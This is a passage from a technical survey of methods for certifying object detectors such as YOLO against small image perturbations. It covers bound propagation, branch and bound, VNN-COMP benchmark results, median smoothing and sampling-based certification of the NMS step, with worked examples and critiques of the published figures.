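The example with two pixels, on which plain ranges did badly, shows what the lines gain. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit outputs x₁ + x₂, another outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a unit in the next layer adds the two results. Suppose we want to prove that this sum stays below 1.25. Plain ranges only show that it is at most 1.4. For the linear bound, the input x₁ − x₂ of the uncertain unit lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. Adding x₁ + x₂ gives

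1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.3.

This is tighter because the calculation combines everything that depends on a pixel before taking that pixel's worst value, but it is still not tight enough for the proof.

### Splitting until nothing is uncertain

The third stage, branch and bound, treats the two states of an uncertain unit as separate cases. In the example there is only one such unit:

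- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the unit passes its input on, and the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 1.2.
- If x₁ < x₂, the unit outputs 0, and the sum is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 1.2.

Both limits lie below 1.25, so the property holds.

In a large network, fixing one unit tightens the bounds but rarely settles the query, so the verifier splits each open case again on another uncertain unit. A case closes once its bounds prove the property. The search ends with a proof when every case has closed, with a counterexample when the verifier finds an image that violates the property, or without an answer when time runs out. Each split also adds a condition on the input, such as x₁ < x₂. β-CROWN, a component of the tool, uses these conditions when calculating the bounds.

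The number of cases can double with every uncertain unit. Twenty uncertain units have about a million combinations of states, and fifty have about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million per second. Good bounds can avoid most of this work, because settling a case after three splits removes the need to check the combinations below it. But no known method avoids the exponential worst case. Sälzer and Lange proved, in a paper cited by *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), that the underlying problem is NP-complete even for the simplest networks.

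A larger radius makes the search harder. It widens the range of every unit, so more units become uncertain, and it moves the upper line of each uncertain unit further from the graph. An object detector's many outputs and large input make both effects worse.

For a pure ReLU network, the search would eventually finish, because only linear functions remain once the verifier has fixed every unit as active or inactive. The encoding of Elboher and colleagues also contains areas, which are products of widths and heights and remain nonlinear after every unit is fixed. The verifier then has to split the ranges of widths and heights too, and it can keep halving those ranges forever. Elboher and colleagues prove that their procedure always reaches an answer, but the proof assumes that the underlying verifier always does.

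### Results on digits, runways and traffic signs

Elboher and colleagues adopted the network design of Cohen and colleagues and trained three small detectors, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST-OD), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runways (LARD).

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Parameters, without output heads | Label accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-OD | 90 × 90 | 10 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.86 |
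| GTSRB | 64 × 64 | 43 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.73 |
| LARD | 224 × 224 | 1 | 16.9 million | not applicable | 0.52 |

The queries covered the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 noise sizes, for a total of 1,700 queries per dataset. As expected, the share of queries that ended in a proof rose as the noise shrank.

The traffic-sign results depend heavily on the IoU threshold. At a noise size of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels if values run from 0 to 1, the verifier found counterexamples for 4 images at τ = 0.5, 28 at τ = 0.6 and 58 at τ = 0.7. At a noise size of 0.0001, a fortieth of a grey level, it proved all 100 images safe at τ = 0.5, but only 84 at τ = 0.6 and 55 at τ = 0.7. Noise that weak should hardly move a box, so most of the images it could not prove safe at τ = 0.7 probably had an IoU near or below 0.7 before any noise was added, given that the network's average is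 0.73.

Elboher and colleagues also compared their method with that of Cohen and colleagues on digits and runways, limiting each query to five minutes. They used CROWN-IBP as the older method's first step and included both of that method's ways of bounding the IoU.

| Method | Digits: proved / refuted / open | Runways: proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, IoU operation by operation | 207 / 0 / 473 | 235 / 0 / 485 |
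| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU bound | 240 / 0 / 440 | 263 / 0 / 457 |
| α,β-CROWN, IoU as extra layers | 183 / 240 / 257 | 135 / 259 / 286 |

The last runway entry contains a mistake. Its three numbers add up to 680, while those in each of the other runway entries add up to 720, and the paper's text gives 434 settled runway queries, not 394. If the verifier proved 175 queries instead of 135, both totals would match.

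Elboher and colleagues emphasize that their method settles about 70% more queries than the best older one, but the whole gain comes from counterexamples, which the older method can't produce. The older method proves more queries on both datasets, even with its cruder IoU bound. This is surprising because α,β-CROWN is the more powerful tool, and Elboher and colleagues don't discuss it. The extra layers may be the cause, since the verifier has to bound several products in a row there, while the exact IoU bound of Cohen and colleagues loses no precision at this step. The comparison omits full CROWN, which did best in the tests of Cohen and colleagues, because the setting did not support the chosen noise sizes.

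In practice one would use both tools. If both are sound and ran the same queries, the 240 digit queries that the older method proved cannot overlap with the 240 for which the newer one found counterexamples. Together they would have settled at least 480 of the 680 digit queries, compared with 423 for α,β-CROWN alone.

On clean runway images, the network's average IoU is 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, so many of its boxes presumably fall short without any noise. Unless Elboher and colleagues removed those images beforehand, some of the 259 runway counterexamples reflect the detector's poor accuracy more than a lack of robustness.

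The reported running times make the method look faster than it is. They average 2.7 seconds for digits and 1.6 for runways, against about a hundredth of a second for the older method. But if all 257 unresolved digit queries had run for the full five minutes, they alone would have raised the average above 110 seconds. So either the average excludes them or the verifier stopped early on most of them. Elboher and colleagues also report averages of 0.005 seconds for a refutation and 0.011 for a proof, but these cover only the five largest and five smallest noise sizes, where queries tend to be easy, and exclude every query that timed out.

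### A shrunken YOLO in the yearly competition

These networks output a single box. The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP is the best measure of what general-purpose verifiers can do on a detector with many candidate boxes. The α,β-CROWN team, which contributed the benchmark, replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and trained the result on attacked images, which tends to make proofs easier.

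The network takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and divides it into a 13 by 13 grid of cells. Each cell predicts five boxes, and each box has 25 numbers. Four give its position and size and one gives its confidence, which leaves 20 for the classes. A tool has to prove that on every perturbed image at least one box still predicts the original object with a confidence above a set threshold. A counterexample is a perturbed image on which every box fails to do so.

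Branch and bound has an advantage because the successful box may differ from one perturbed image to the next. Separate bounds on each box can prove the property only if one box succeeds for every perturbed image. After a split, the verifier can use a different box in each case.

There are 72 instances. The rules allow at most six hours for all of them together, so the average limit is five minutes per instance. The published description gives no radius, which means that the results can't be converted into grey levels or compared with those for runways. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports results for four tools:

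| Tool | Approach | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Geometric sets that enclose the possible outputs; a probabilistic method for larger networks | 71 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | 61 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Splitting guided by techniques from logic solvers | 52 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Geometric sets with branch and bound, on a machine without a GPU | 40 | 0 |

NNV's 71 results on YOLO may not all be formal proofs. The tool has a second method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Its developers choose the method for each benchmark, and the report does not state which one they used for YOLO. On another benchmark, which used two CIFAR-100 image classifiers, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19. When the organisers recounted the results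 with a small numerical tolerance, they marked exactly 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. The YOLO results could not reveal such a conflict because no tool found a counterexample there.

The 61 instances (85%) that α,β-CROWN proved are the more cautious measure, although its own team designed the benchmark. α,β-CROWN also has the better record on SoundnessBench, a set of 50 queries from the same team that each contain a hidden counterexample. It found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT wrongly claimed 12 proofs and a tool called CORA wrongly claimed 18. A verifier may be sound in theory and still have bugs. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* is part of a growing body of research on this.

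Ladner and colleagues list YOLO in the competition's regular track for 2026. In 2025 it was in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants wanted to include. Seven tools signed up for benchmarks that include YOLO, up from four with results in 2025. PyRAT now runs on a machine with a GPU. Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second across all benchmarks. The YOLO task seems unchanged, with one network, 72 instances and its original name, "yolo_2023".

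The competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a format for writing properties that allows nonlinear operations. The earlier format did not, so anyone who wanted an IoU condition had to build it into the network, as Elboher and colleagues did.

### How far this is from a deployed detector

An image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 colour values. The usual YOLO input of 640 by 640 pixels has 1,228,800, about 150 times as many, and the network produces ten times as many candidate boxes. A pedestrian who takes up a tenth of the image height is 64 pixels tall in the large image and 5 in the small one. (The competition's overview table can't be used to compare the networks themselves, because it lists 22,000 to 37 million parameters for a single network.) Memory is also an obstacle. Most tools in the competition used a GPU with 24 gigabytes, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a full-size YOLO would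 need more than 5,000 gigabytes even for basic bound propagation.

Two other benchmarks from 2025 are at opposite extremes of input size. One uses a YOLO network for which only two input numbers can vary. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN each settled all 39 of its instances, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. The other, named after the company Collins Aerospace, uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million input values, as many as a full-size YOLO image. The same two tools refuted all six of its instances. An attack still works at this size because it needs only a series of forward and backward passes. It is unknown whether the tools could have proved a true property of that network, because all six properties tested were false.

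Even a complete set of proofs on the YOLO benchmark would leave out much of what a driver or pilot relies on. The property applies to the raw outputs, before non-maximum suppression (NMS), which can still delete the good box and keep a badly placed one. The detector then misses the object even though the proof is correct.

The description also doesn't specify how closely the successful box has to fit. Because the older format had no nonlinear operations, the property probably checks only the confidence and class of boxes chosen in advance, not the position of their edges. Extra boxes don't count as failures. If a perturbation makes the detector report a car where there is none, and the vehicle brakes for it, the property still holds as long as the detector also boxes the real object.

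## Median smoothing of detectors on everyday photographs

A verifier must analyze every operation it covers, which makes non-maximum suppression (NMS) awkward to include. Chiang and colleagues avoid this problem by running the detector on many noisy copies of a photograph and deriving the certificate from the spread of the outputs. This requires no analysis of the detector's internals, and the certificate covers NMS and every other processing step. In 2020 they used this method to produce the first certificates for full-size detectors, without retraining them, on photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

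### Voting on a label, averaging a coordinate

Median smoothing is based on randomized smoothing, a method for classifiers. Randomized smoothing classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Each copy is made by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. A small perturbation of the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly. The new distribution overlaps almost entirely with the old one, so the share of copies that receive each label can't change much.

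*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the radius within which the winning label can't change as

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁)],

where E₀ is a cautious estimate of the winner's vote share and E₁ one of the runner-up's. Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. If "car" gets 95% of the votes, another label gets 5% and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.41 in the ℓ2 norm.

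A box edge is a number, so the obvious counterpart of a vote is an average. Chiang and colleagues show why this works badly. If an edge can lie anywhere between l and u and its average over the noise is g, the average after a perturbation of size ε is only guaranteed to stay between

l + (u − l) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − l)/(u − l)) ± ε/σ).

In an image 640 pixels wide, with Chiang and colleagues' values of ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, a left edge that averages 320 is guaranteed to stay between 48 and 592, which is most of the image. The formula uses only the average and the limits, so it gives the same range whether all the noisy outputs lie within a pixel of 320 or half of them are 0 and the other half 640. The range is somewhat narrower near the border of the image, where an edge that averages 32 stays between 1 and 268.

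Averages also react strongly to outliers. Suppose 95% of the noisy copies put the left edge at 100 and the other 5% put it at 600, because the detector has picked up a different object there. The average is 125, where neither object has an edge, while the median is still 100. A median always equals a value that the detector really produced for that coordinate. (Chiang and colleagues take the median of each coordinate separately, so the final box may still combine edges from different runs.)

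### The percentile theorem

Write h_p(x) for the value below which a share p of the detector's outputs fall when it runs on noisy copies of x. The median is h₀.₅(x). The theorem says that for every perturbation δ with an ℓ2 size below ε,

h_a(x) ≤ h₀.₅(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ).

With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, ε/σ is 1.44, so a is 0.075 and b is 0.925. The median on every perturbed image in the set therefore lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs on the original image. If those percentiles are 96 and 105 for a left edge, no allowed perturbation can push the smoothed edge outside that range, and establishing this doesn't require examining any perturbed image.

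The proof turns the question about a number into a question with a yes-or-no answer, because averages behave well there.

1. Let t be the 92.5th percentile on the original image. For each noisy copy, ask whether the output is at most t. The share of copies with the answer "yes" is 0.925.
2. That share is the average of a function that is always 0 or 1. A known result says that σ × Φ⁻¹(share) changes by no more than the distance the image moves.
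3. On the original image Φ⁻¹(share) is 1.44. A perturbation of 0.36 lowers it by at most 0.36/0.25 = 1.44, so it is still at least 0.
4. The share on the perturbed image is then at least Φ(0) = 50%. At least half of its noisy copies give an output of at most t, so its median is at most t.

The lower limit follows in the same way. The reason for step 2 is geometric. An attacker wants to shift the cloud of noisy copies so that as many of them as possible give outputs above t. Before the shift, 7.5% of them do. In the best arrangement for the attacker, these copies all lie beyond a flat boundary 1.44 standard deviations from the centre. Moving the centre by that distance puts it on the boundary, so half of the cloud then gives outputs above t. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that no other arrangement gives the attacker a larger share.

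A reviewer of Chiang and colleagues' paper noticed that its original definition of the lower percentile doesn't always give a value. The definition was the largest y such that at most a fraction p of the outputs are less than or equal to y. If a detector always outputs 0, every y below 0 meets this condition but 0 itself doesn't, so there is no largest y. The published version uses the supremum instead, which is 0 in this example.

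The theorem does not involve the number of pixels, so the method works on large images. But the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels on every value, whereas a perturbation of size 0.36, spread evenly over a 640 by 480 image, is a tenth of a grey level. Doubling σ to 0.5 would move the percentiles closer to the median, to 23.6 and 76.4, but the detector's outputs would vary more because its input would be twice as noisy.

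### Limits from 2,000 samples

Nobody can compute the true percentiles exactly, so Chiang and colleagues draw n = 2,000 noisy copies and sort the outputs for each coordinate into K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ K₂₀₀₀. They then choose a position q such that K_q is almost certainly at or above the true 92.5th percentile.

K_q is too low only if q or more samples fall below that percentile. Each sample does so with a probability of at most b = 0.925, independently of the others, so the number of samples below it follows a binomial distribution at worst. The chance that K_q is a valid upper limit is therefore at least

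Σ (from i = 0 to q − 1) of C(n, i) × bⁱ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. (The published formula sums from 1 to q, which is off by one position. With 2,000 samples this hardly matters.)

About 1,850 of the 2,000 samples should fall below the true percentile. To reach 99.999% confidence, q has to be about 1,900, and at the lower end the safe choice is about the 100th value instead of the 150th. Sampling therefore widens the range by about 2.5 percentage points at each end. This confidence applies to each limit separately. An image with ten boxes has 100 limits, two for each of the four edges and the label of every box, and all 100 hold together with at least 99.9% confidence.

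Using fewer samples would take less computation but give weaker certificates. With 200 samples, the safe upper limit is the 199th smallest value, so two unusually large outputs can make it too high to be useful. With fewer than 148, even the largest value is not a safe limit at this confidence, and nothing can be certified at ε = 0.36. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same trade-off for classifiers among the number of samples, the risk of wrongly claiming robustness and the risk of wrongly denying it.

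### Making a fixed vector out of a list of boxes

The theorem bounds one number in a fixed position, but a detector returns a list whose length and order change with the noise. Chiang and colleagues therefore convert every list into a vector with a fixed number of slots. They sort the boxes, write each box's four coordinates and label into the next slot, and fill the remaining slots with ∞. Then they compute the median and its bounds for each coordinate in each slot.

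The order in which the boxes are sorted strongly affects the certificates. Suppose a street scene contains a car with its left edge at 100, a pedestrian at 300 and another car at 500, and the detector finds both cars in every noisy copy but the pedestrian in only 80%. When the boxes are sorted from left to right, slot 2 holds the pedestrian in 80% of the copies and the right-hand car in 20%, so the limits on its left edge are 300 and 500. Slot 3 holds the right-hand car in 80% of the copies and ∞ in the rest. Neither slot gives a usable certificate, even though the detector found the right-hand car in every copy.

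Sorting the boxes into bins prevents much of this. If each class has its own slots, the pedestrian can't move a car into a different slot, and both cars get tight limits. Chiang and colleagues also tried binning by position, using a 3 by 3 grid over the image, and binning by class and position together. With a grid, however, noise can push the centre of a box across a grid line and into another bin.

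The pedestrian stays uncertified whichever bins are used. An empty slot counts as ∞, so the upper limit is finite only if the slot is filled in about 95% of the noisy copies. An object can therefore be certified only if the detector finds it in nearly every copy, despite the heavy noise.

The last step computes an IoU from the limits. Suppose the true box runs from 100 to 200 in both directions, and the limits are 96 to 105 for the left edge, 190 to 204 for the right, 97 to 106 for the top and 195 to 203 for the bottom. Of the 16 boxes with every edge at one of its limits, the worst runs from 105 to 190 horizontally and from 106 to 195 vertically. Its IoU with the true box is 0.76, which is above Chiang and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. The label must also be the same at both limits.

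### Certified precision and recall

Recall is the share of true objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Both have certified versions:

- Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the number of true objects.
- Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the largest number of boxes the smoothed detector could output under any allowed perturbation.

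To get that largest number of boxes, one counts every slot that some perturbation might fill, including any slot that is full in more than about 7.5% of the noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues write that they count the "certifiably non-empty" slots, but this is probably a slip, because taken literally it would give the smallest possible number. Counting every slot that might be filled makes certified precision a check on false detections, which the competition's YOLO property does not cover.

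The table shows the results for YOLOv3 on the first 500 test images, counting only boxes with a confidence score of at least 0.8. The last column is recall divided by precision, which are in the two columns before it.

| ε | Percentiles | Precision | Recall | Possible boxes per 100 true objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 50 | 89.30% | 16.07% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 34.5 to 65.5 | 63.13% | 13.46% | 21 |
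| 0.25 | 15.9 to 84.1 | 41.39% | 10.79% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 7.5 to 92.5 | 28.86% | 9.10% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 to 97.7 | 15.82% | 6.78% | 43 |

Precision falls faster than recall because a larger ε lowers it in two ways. The limits on each box widen, so fewer boxes are certifiably correct, which lowers both precision and recall. The lower percentile also drops, so boxes that appear in fewer noisy copies count as possible outputs, which lowers only precision. As ε rises from 0 to 0.36, the number of certifiably correct boxes per 100 objects falls from 16 to 9 and the number of possible boxes rises from 18 to 32, so the two effects contribute about equally to the drop in precision.

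Of the objects that the smoothed detector finds on clean images, 57% still have a certificate at ε = 0.36. Certified recall is low mostly because the smoothed detector finds few objects at this strict score threshold, even on clean images. The count of possible boxes is pessimistic because a single perturbation may not be able to produce them all at once.

The submitted paper used these 500 images throughout. A reviewer objected that they might not be a random sample and that the differences between the sorting methods were smaller than the likely sampling error. The published version uses all 5,000 test images for its main results and keeps the smaller set only for the comparison across radii. On the full set, the same settings give a clean precision of 91.93% and a clean recall of 20.87%, with a certified precision of 29.73% and a certified recall of 11.44% at ε = 0.36. Clean recall is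 almost five points higher than on the first 500 images, which supports the reviewer's concern about the sample. The conference's meta-reviewer called the response of Chiang and colleagues to the reviews "critical" for acceptance.

### Three detectors and their average precision

Reviewers also asked for more than one detector and for the field's standard score, average precision (AP). A detector's precision and recall depend on how high a score a box needs to count, and AP is the area under the curve that the two trace as this threshold varies. The published results, at ε = 0.36 and an IoU threshold of 0.5, are:

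| Detector | AP, original | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's AP by about a third even without an attack. Some of that loss may come from the measurement. Chiang and colleagues evaluate the smoothed detector at only five score thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.8, and add up the area under the resulting steps, which understates its true AP. If the original detector's AP comes from a full curve, the real loss is smaller.

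AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a certified AP of 4% reflects both low recall and low precision, and is not the share of objects that have a certificate. At a score threshold of 0.8, certified recall is 11.44% and certified precision is 29.73%. Their product, 3.4%, makes up most of the 4%.

Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each one. Without smoothing, they are slightly more accurate than YOLOv3, but their certified AP is less than half of YOLOv3's. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising and offer no explanation. The result shows that a detector's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can be certified, since a certificate depends on how consistent the outputs are under noise.

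### What sorting, bins and denoising contribute

The detectors had not been trained on images with 64 grey levels of noise, so Chiang and colleagues put a denoiser in front of them, a separate network that removes most of the noise from each copy. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because the theorem holds for any function of the noisy image, and that function can include the denoiser. They used an existing denoiser, DnCNN, with weights that another group had trained for σ = 0.25.

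The table gives AP and certified AP for YOLOv3 on all 5,000 images. The columns differ in how the boxes are sorted and whether the denoiser is used.

| Bins | By score, denoised | By position, denoised | By position, not denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% | 5.85% / 0.14% |
| Class | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% | 8.58% / 0.32% |
| Position | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% | 8.03% / 0.32% |
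| Class and position | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% | 9.49% / 0.44% |

(The best setting has slightly different values here and in the comparison of detectors, and Chiang and colleagues don't say why.)

The denoiser has the largest effect, raising the best certified AP about tenfold from 0.44%. Bins more than triple the certified AP when the boxes are sorted by position. Both changes help because they make the outputs in each slot agree more often.

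Sorting boxes by position usually works better than sorting them by score, but it can reduce certified recall when the score threshold is lowered. In an ordinary detector, lowering the threshold can only raise recall, because it admits more boxes. In the smoothed detector without bins, certified recall with position sorting falls from 6.80% to 3.80% as the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.1, probably because a low-scoring extra box near the start of the list shifts all the boxes after it into other slots. Sorting by score puts low-scoring boxes at the end, where they don't shift the others, and certified recall rises slightly, from 6.00% to 7.03%.

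A good part of the limitation on these certificates comes from how lists of detections are converted to vectors. In the street scene above, the right-hand car loses its certificate because of a pedestrian elsewhere in the image, although the detector's output for the car is stable. Chiang and colleagues suggest learning a better conversion.

### How loose the bounds are

A reviewer asked for an attack designed for the smoothed detector, to put the low certified figures in context. Chiang and colleagues adapted DAG, an existing attack. At each of 20 steps, the attack uses five noisy copies of the image to estimate which way to change it. Within the certified radius, it lowered recall by only 1.1%, whereas the certificates allow recall to fall by almost half. The researchers conclude that the bounds are probably quite loose.

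That is plausible, because the certificate is conservative. It assumes the worst arrangement of outputs for every coordinate, the worst position for each edge of a box, and the worst perturbation for each object, all independently, whereas a real attacker has to choose one perturbation for the whole image. But the attack is weak evidence, because five noisy copies give only a rough estimate of how the median of 2,000 will react. A stronger attack might do considerably more damage.

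### The detector that has the certificate

All these guarantees apply only to the smoothed detector, and *Position* makes the same point about smoothed classifiers. The original YOLOv3 might miss a pedestrian at a perturbation far below 0.36 even if the smoothed version is certified for that pedestrian, because a single image on which the original fails hardly affects a median over many noisy copies of the image. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the network unchanged, but their guarantee is weaker.

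The smoothed detector that can be run differs slightly from the certified one, because the theorem bounds the exact median while the program outputs the middle of 2,000 sampled values. At the confidence used here, that middle value could lie anywhere between about the 45th and 55th percentiles. The theorem extends to every percentile p, with limits Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± ε/σ), so the limits can be widened to cover this range. At ε = 0.36, they move from the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles to about the 6th and 94th, before allowing for the error in estimating them.

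### Tighter bounds and fewer runs

Later work has revived the average. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, observe that a bound can be much tighter if it uses more than the average and the range of possible outputs. Let C be the variance of the outputs under noise and T the largest acceptable change in the average. They prove that the average changes by less than T within a radius of

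R = σ × √ln(1 + T²/C).

For a box edge that varies with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, a tolerance of 10 pixels and σ = 0.25, this gives R = 0.39, where the older bound on the average gave nothing useful. Their better bound also uses G, the steepness with which the average changes as the image changes. The largest possible change at radius R is then

√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G.

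If the edge responds linearly to the noise, σ²G² equals C, the first term vanishes, and the radius rises to 0.83, the same value the median theorem gives.

The median still has an advantage for detectors, because a predicted edge can jump far between noisy copies of the same photograph. If 5% of the copies put the edge 500 pixels too far to the right, the variance becomes so large that the radius computed from it alone shrinks to 0.02. Knowing G could raise the radius to at most 0.09. The median theorem still gives about 0.4, ignoring sampling error. Zhang and Frank tested their bounds on a network that estimates the rotation angle of handwritten digits, where such jumps may be rarer, and not on a detector.

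*Beyond Classification* (2025) studies the step before the median, using diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to denoise images for unmodified vision models. It looks at tasks other than classification. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies median smoothing to networks that rate image quality. *FS-IQA* (2025) adds the noise to the features that such a network extracts from the image, instead of to the image. *COMMIT* (2024) uses median smoothing for detectors that combine a camera with lidar.

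The number of runs has proved harder to reduce for detectors than for classifiers. For classifiers, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how the noise passes through a linear approximation of the classifier around the image. This makes certification almost ten times faster. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote. The training images still require thousands of noisy runs each, but a new image needs only one run of the second network. A calibration step then reduces the prediction to a cautious lower bound on the winner's vote share.

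Both methods certify one label per image. A detector would need reliable limits on the percentiles of every coordinate in every slot, and a linear approximation would have to handle boxes that appear and disappear. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described median smoothing as hard to deploy where response time is critical because it takes 2,000 runs per detection, though they find it attractive that the method certifies boxes and labels directly.

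## Sampling-based certification of the full YOLO pipeline

Median smoothing certifies full-size detectors by altering them. Liu and colleagues instead run an unmodified YOLO network on tens of thousands of randomly perturbed copies of an image and use the results to estimate a region that contains nearly all of the network's outputs. They then try to prove that NMS keeps a correct box for the object for every output in that region. If the proof succeeds, they have 98% confidence that at least 98% of random perturbations leave the object detected. This PAC guarantee against disappearance does not cover every perturbation.

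### Estimating the output region

Liu and colleagues first draw 30,000 perturbed copies of the image and record how far each number in the network's raw output moves from its value on the clean image, with a minimum of 0.001. These distances set the relative widths of the ranges that make up the region, one for each output number and centred on its clean value. They then draw 5,000 new copies and find the smallest factor c by which all the ranges must be scaled for the region to contain every new output.

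Suppose that in the first draw a candidate's centre moves by at most 3 pixels and its score, which is 0.80 on the clean image, changes by at most 0.06. In the second draw, one copy moves the centre by 3.3 pixels, the score stays within its earlier range, and no other number exceeds its own range by more than 10%. Then c is 1.1, so the region allows the centre to move by up to 3.3 pixels and the score to lie between 0.734 and 0.866. The score range grows too because all the ranges are scaled by the same factor. Any one number has a one in seven chance of moving furthest in the second draw, and there are hundreds of thousands of numbers, so c is almost always above 1.

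Sharing one factor makes the ranges wider but keeps the number of samples manageable. The general formula, from a branch of statistics called scenario optimization, requires

N ≥ 2 ln(1/β)/α + 2d + 2d ln(2/α)/α

samples, where d is the number of quantities that the samples determine. The first draw has already fixed the proportions, so the second determines only c, and d is 1. With α = β = 0.0099, the three terms are about 932, 2 and 1,072, which makes 2,007 samples. If the same draw had to set every range separately, d would be the number of ranges, and Liu and colleagues estimate that the formula would then require on the order of a billion samples.

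Even 2,007 samples are more than necessary. The factor c is too small only if all N new copies fall inside a region that covers less than 99.01% of perturbations. This has probability at most 0.9901ᴺ, which drops below 0.0099 at N = 464. The formula in *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for sampling-based verification, gives 898 samples, and the one in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) gives 1,135. By the exact calculation, the 5,000 samples that Liu and colleagues use are enough to show with 99% confidence that the region covers 99.9% of perturbations. The first 30,000 samples help to keep the region small but don't affect whether the guarantee is valid.

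### Checking NMS over the whole region

The next step involves no sampling. It looks for a "safe" candidate box, one that meets two conditions for every output in the region:

- It has the right class, a score of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.
- No rival of the same class can score at least as high, have an IoU of 0.45 or more with it, and have an IoU below τ with the true box.

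One safe candidate is enough to certify the object. The safe candidate is correct for every output in the region, and NMS can delete it only in favour of a box of the same class with at least the same score and an IoU of 0.45 or more with it. The second condition rules out any such box that matches the true box badly, so whether NMS keeps the safe candidate or replaces it, a correct detection remains.

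Liu and colleagues check the conditions by writing them as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables encode the maximums and minimums in the overlap calculation. A commercial solver, Gurobi, finds the lowest IoU that the region allows. Like Elboher and colleagues, they avoid division by asking whether the overlap minus t times the union can be negative, and they narrow down t until they know the lowest IoU to within 0.00001. The check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average, because most rivals are eliminated beforehand.

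The algorithm printed in the paper seems narrower than this definition. It compares a good candidate only with rivals whose class is uncertain, not with those that certainly have the right class. Two overlapping boxes that are both certainly labelled "car" would never be checked against each other, although they are the most likely rivals. The proof uses the full definition, so the error may be only in the printed version, not in the program that produced the results. If the program has the same error, some certificates could be wrong.

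The second condition would not apply to a detector without NMS, such as YOLO26 in its default mode. Instead, one would have to show that the good box stays among the 300 boxes the detector returns.

### Cutting away outputs the network doesn't reach

The region is too large for the same reason that interval bounds are too wide. Each number has its own range, so the region includes outputs in which a box moves as far left and shrinks as much as the ranges allow, even if no perturbation does both. When the NMS check fails, the solver returns an output y for which the object disappears. The next step is to find out whether the network ever produces anything close to y.

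One can't simply look for a sampled output near y. With so many output numbers, even two real outputs are usually far apart. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how far apart real outputs normally are. They take 3,000 sampled outputs, compare each with 10 others, and note the distance A to the farthest and the distance B to the nearest. The constant C is the largest value of B/(A − B) that they find. Then they draw 2,000 new perturbations and measure A and B again, this time from y. The distance from y to the real outputs is, with high probability and apart from a small share of perturbations, at least

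(B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C),

or 0 if this is negative.

For example, suppose the distances between real outputs always run from 8 to 12, so that C is 8/4 = 2. If the distances from y run from 20 to 23, the formula gives (20 − 6)/5 = 2.8. If they run from 8 to 12, it gives 0, because they match the distances from a real output. If y is at a distance t from a real output, the nearest and farthest distances for the two differ by at most t each, which raises the numerator by at most (1 + 2C)t. Dividing by 1 + 2C limits the increase in the result to t.

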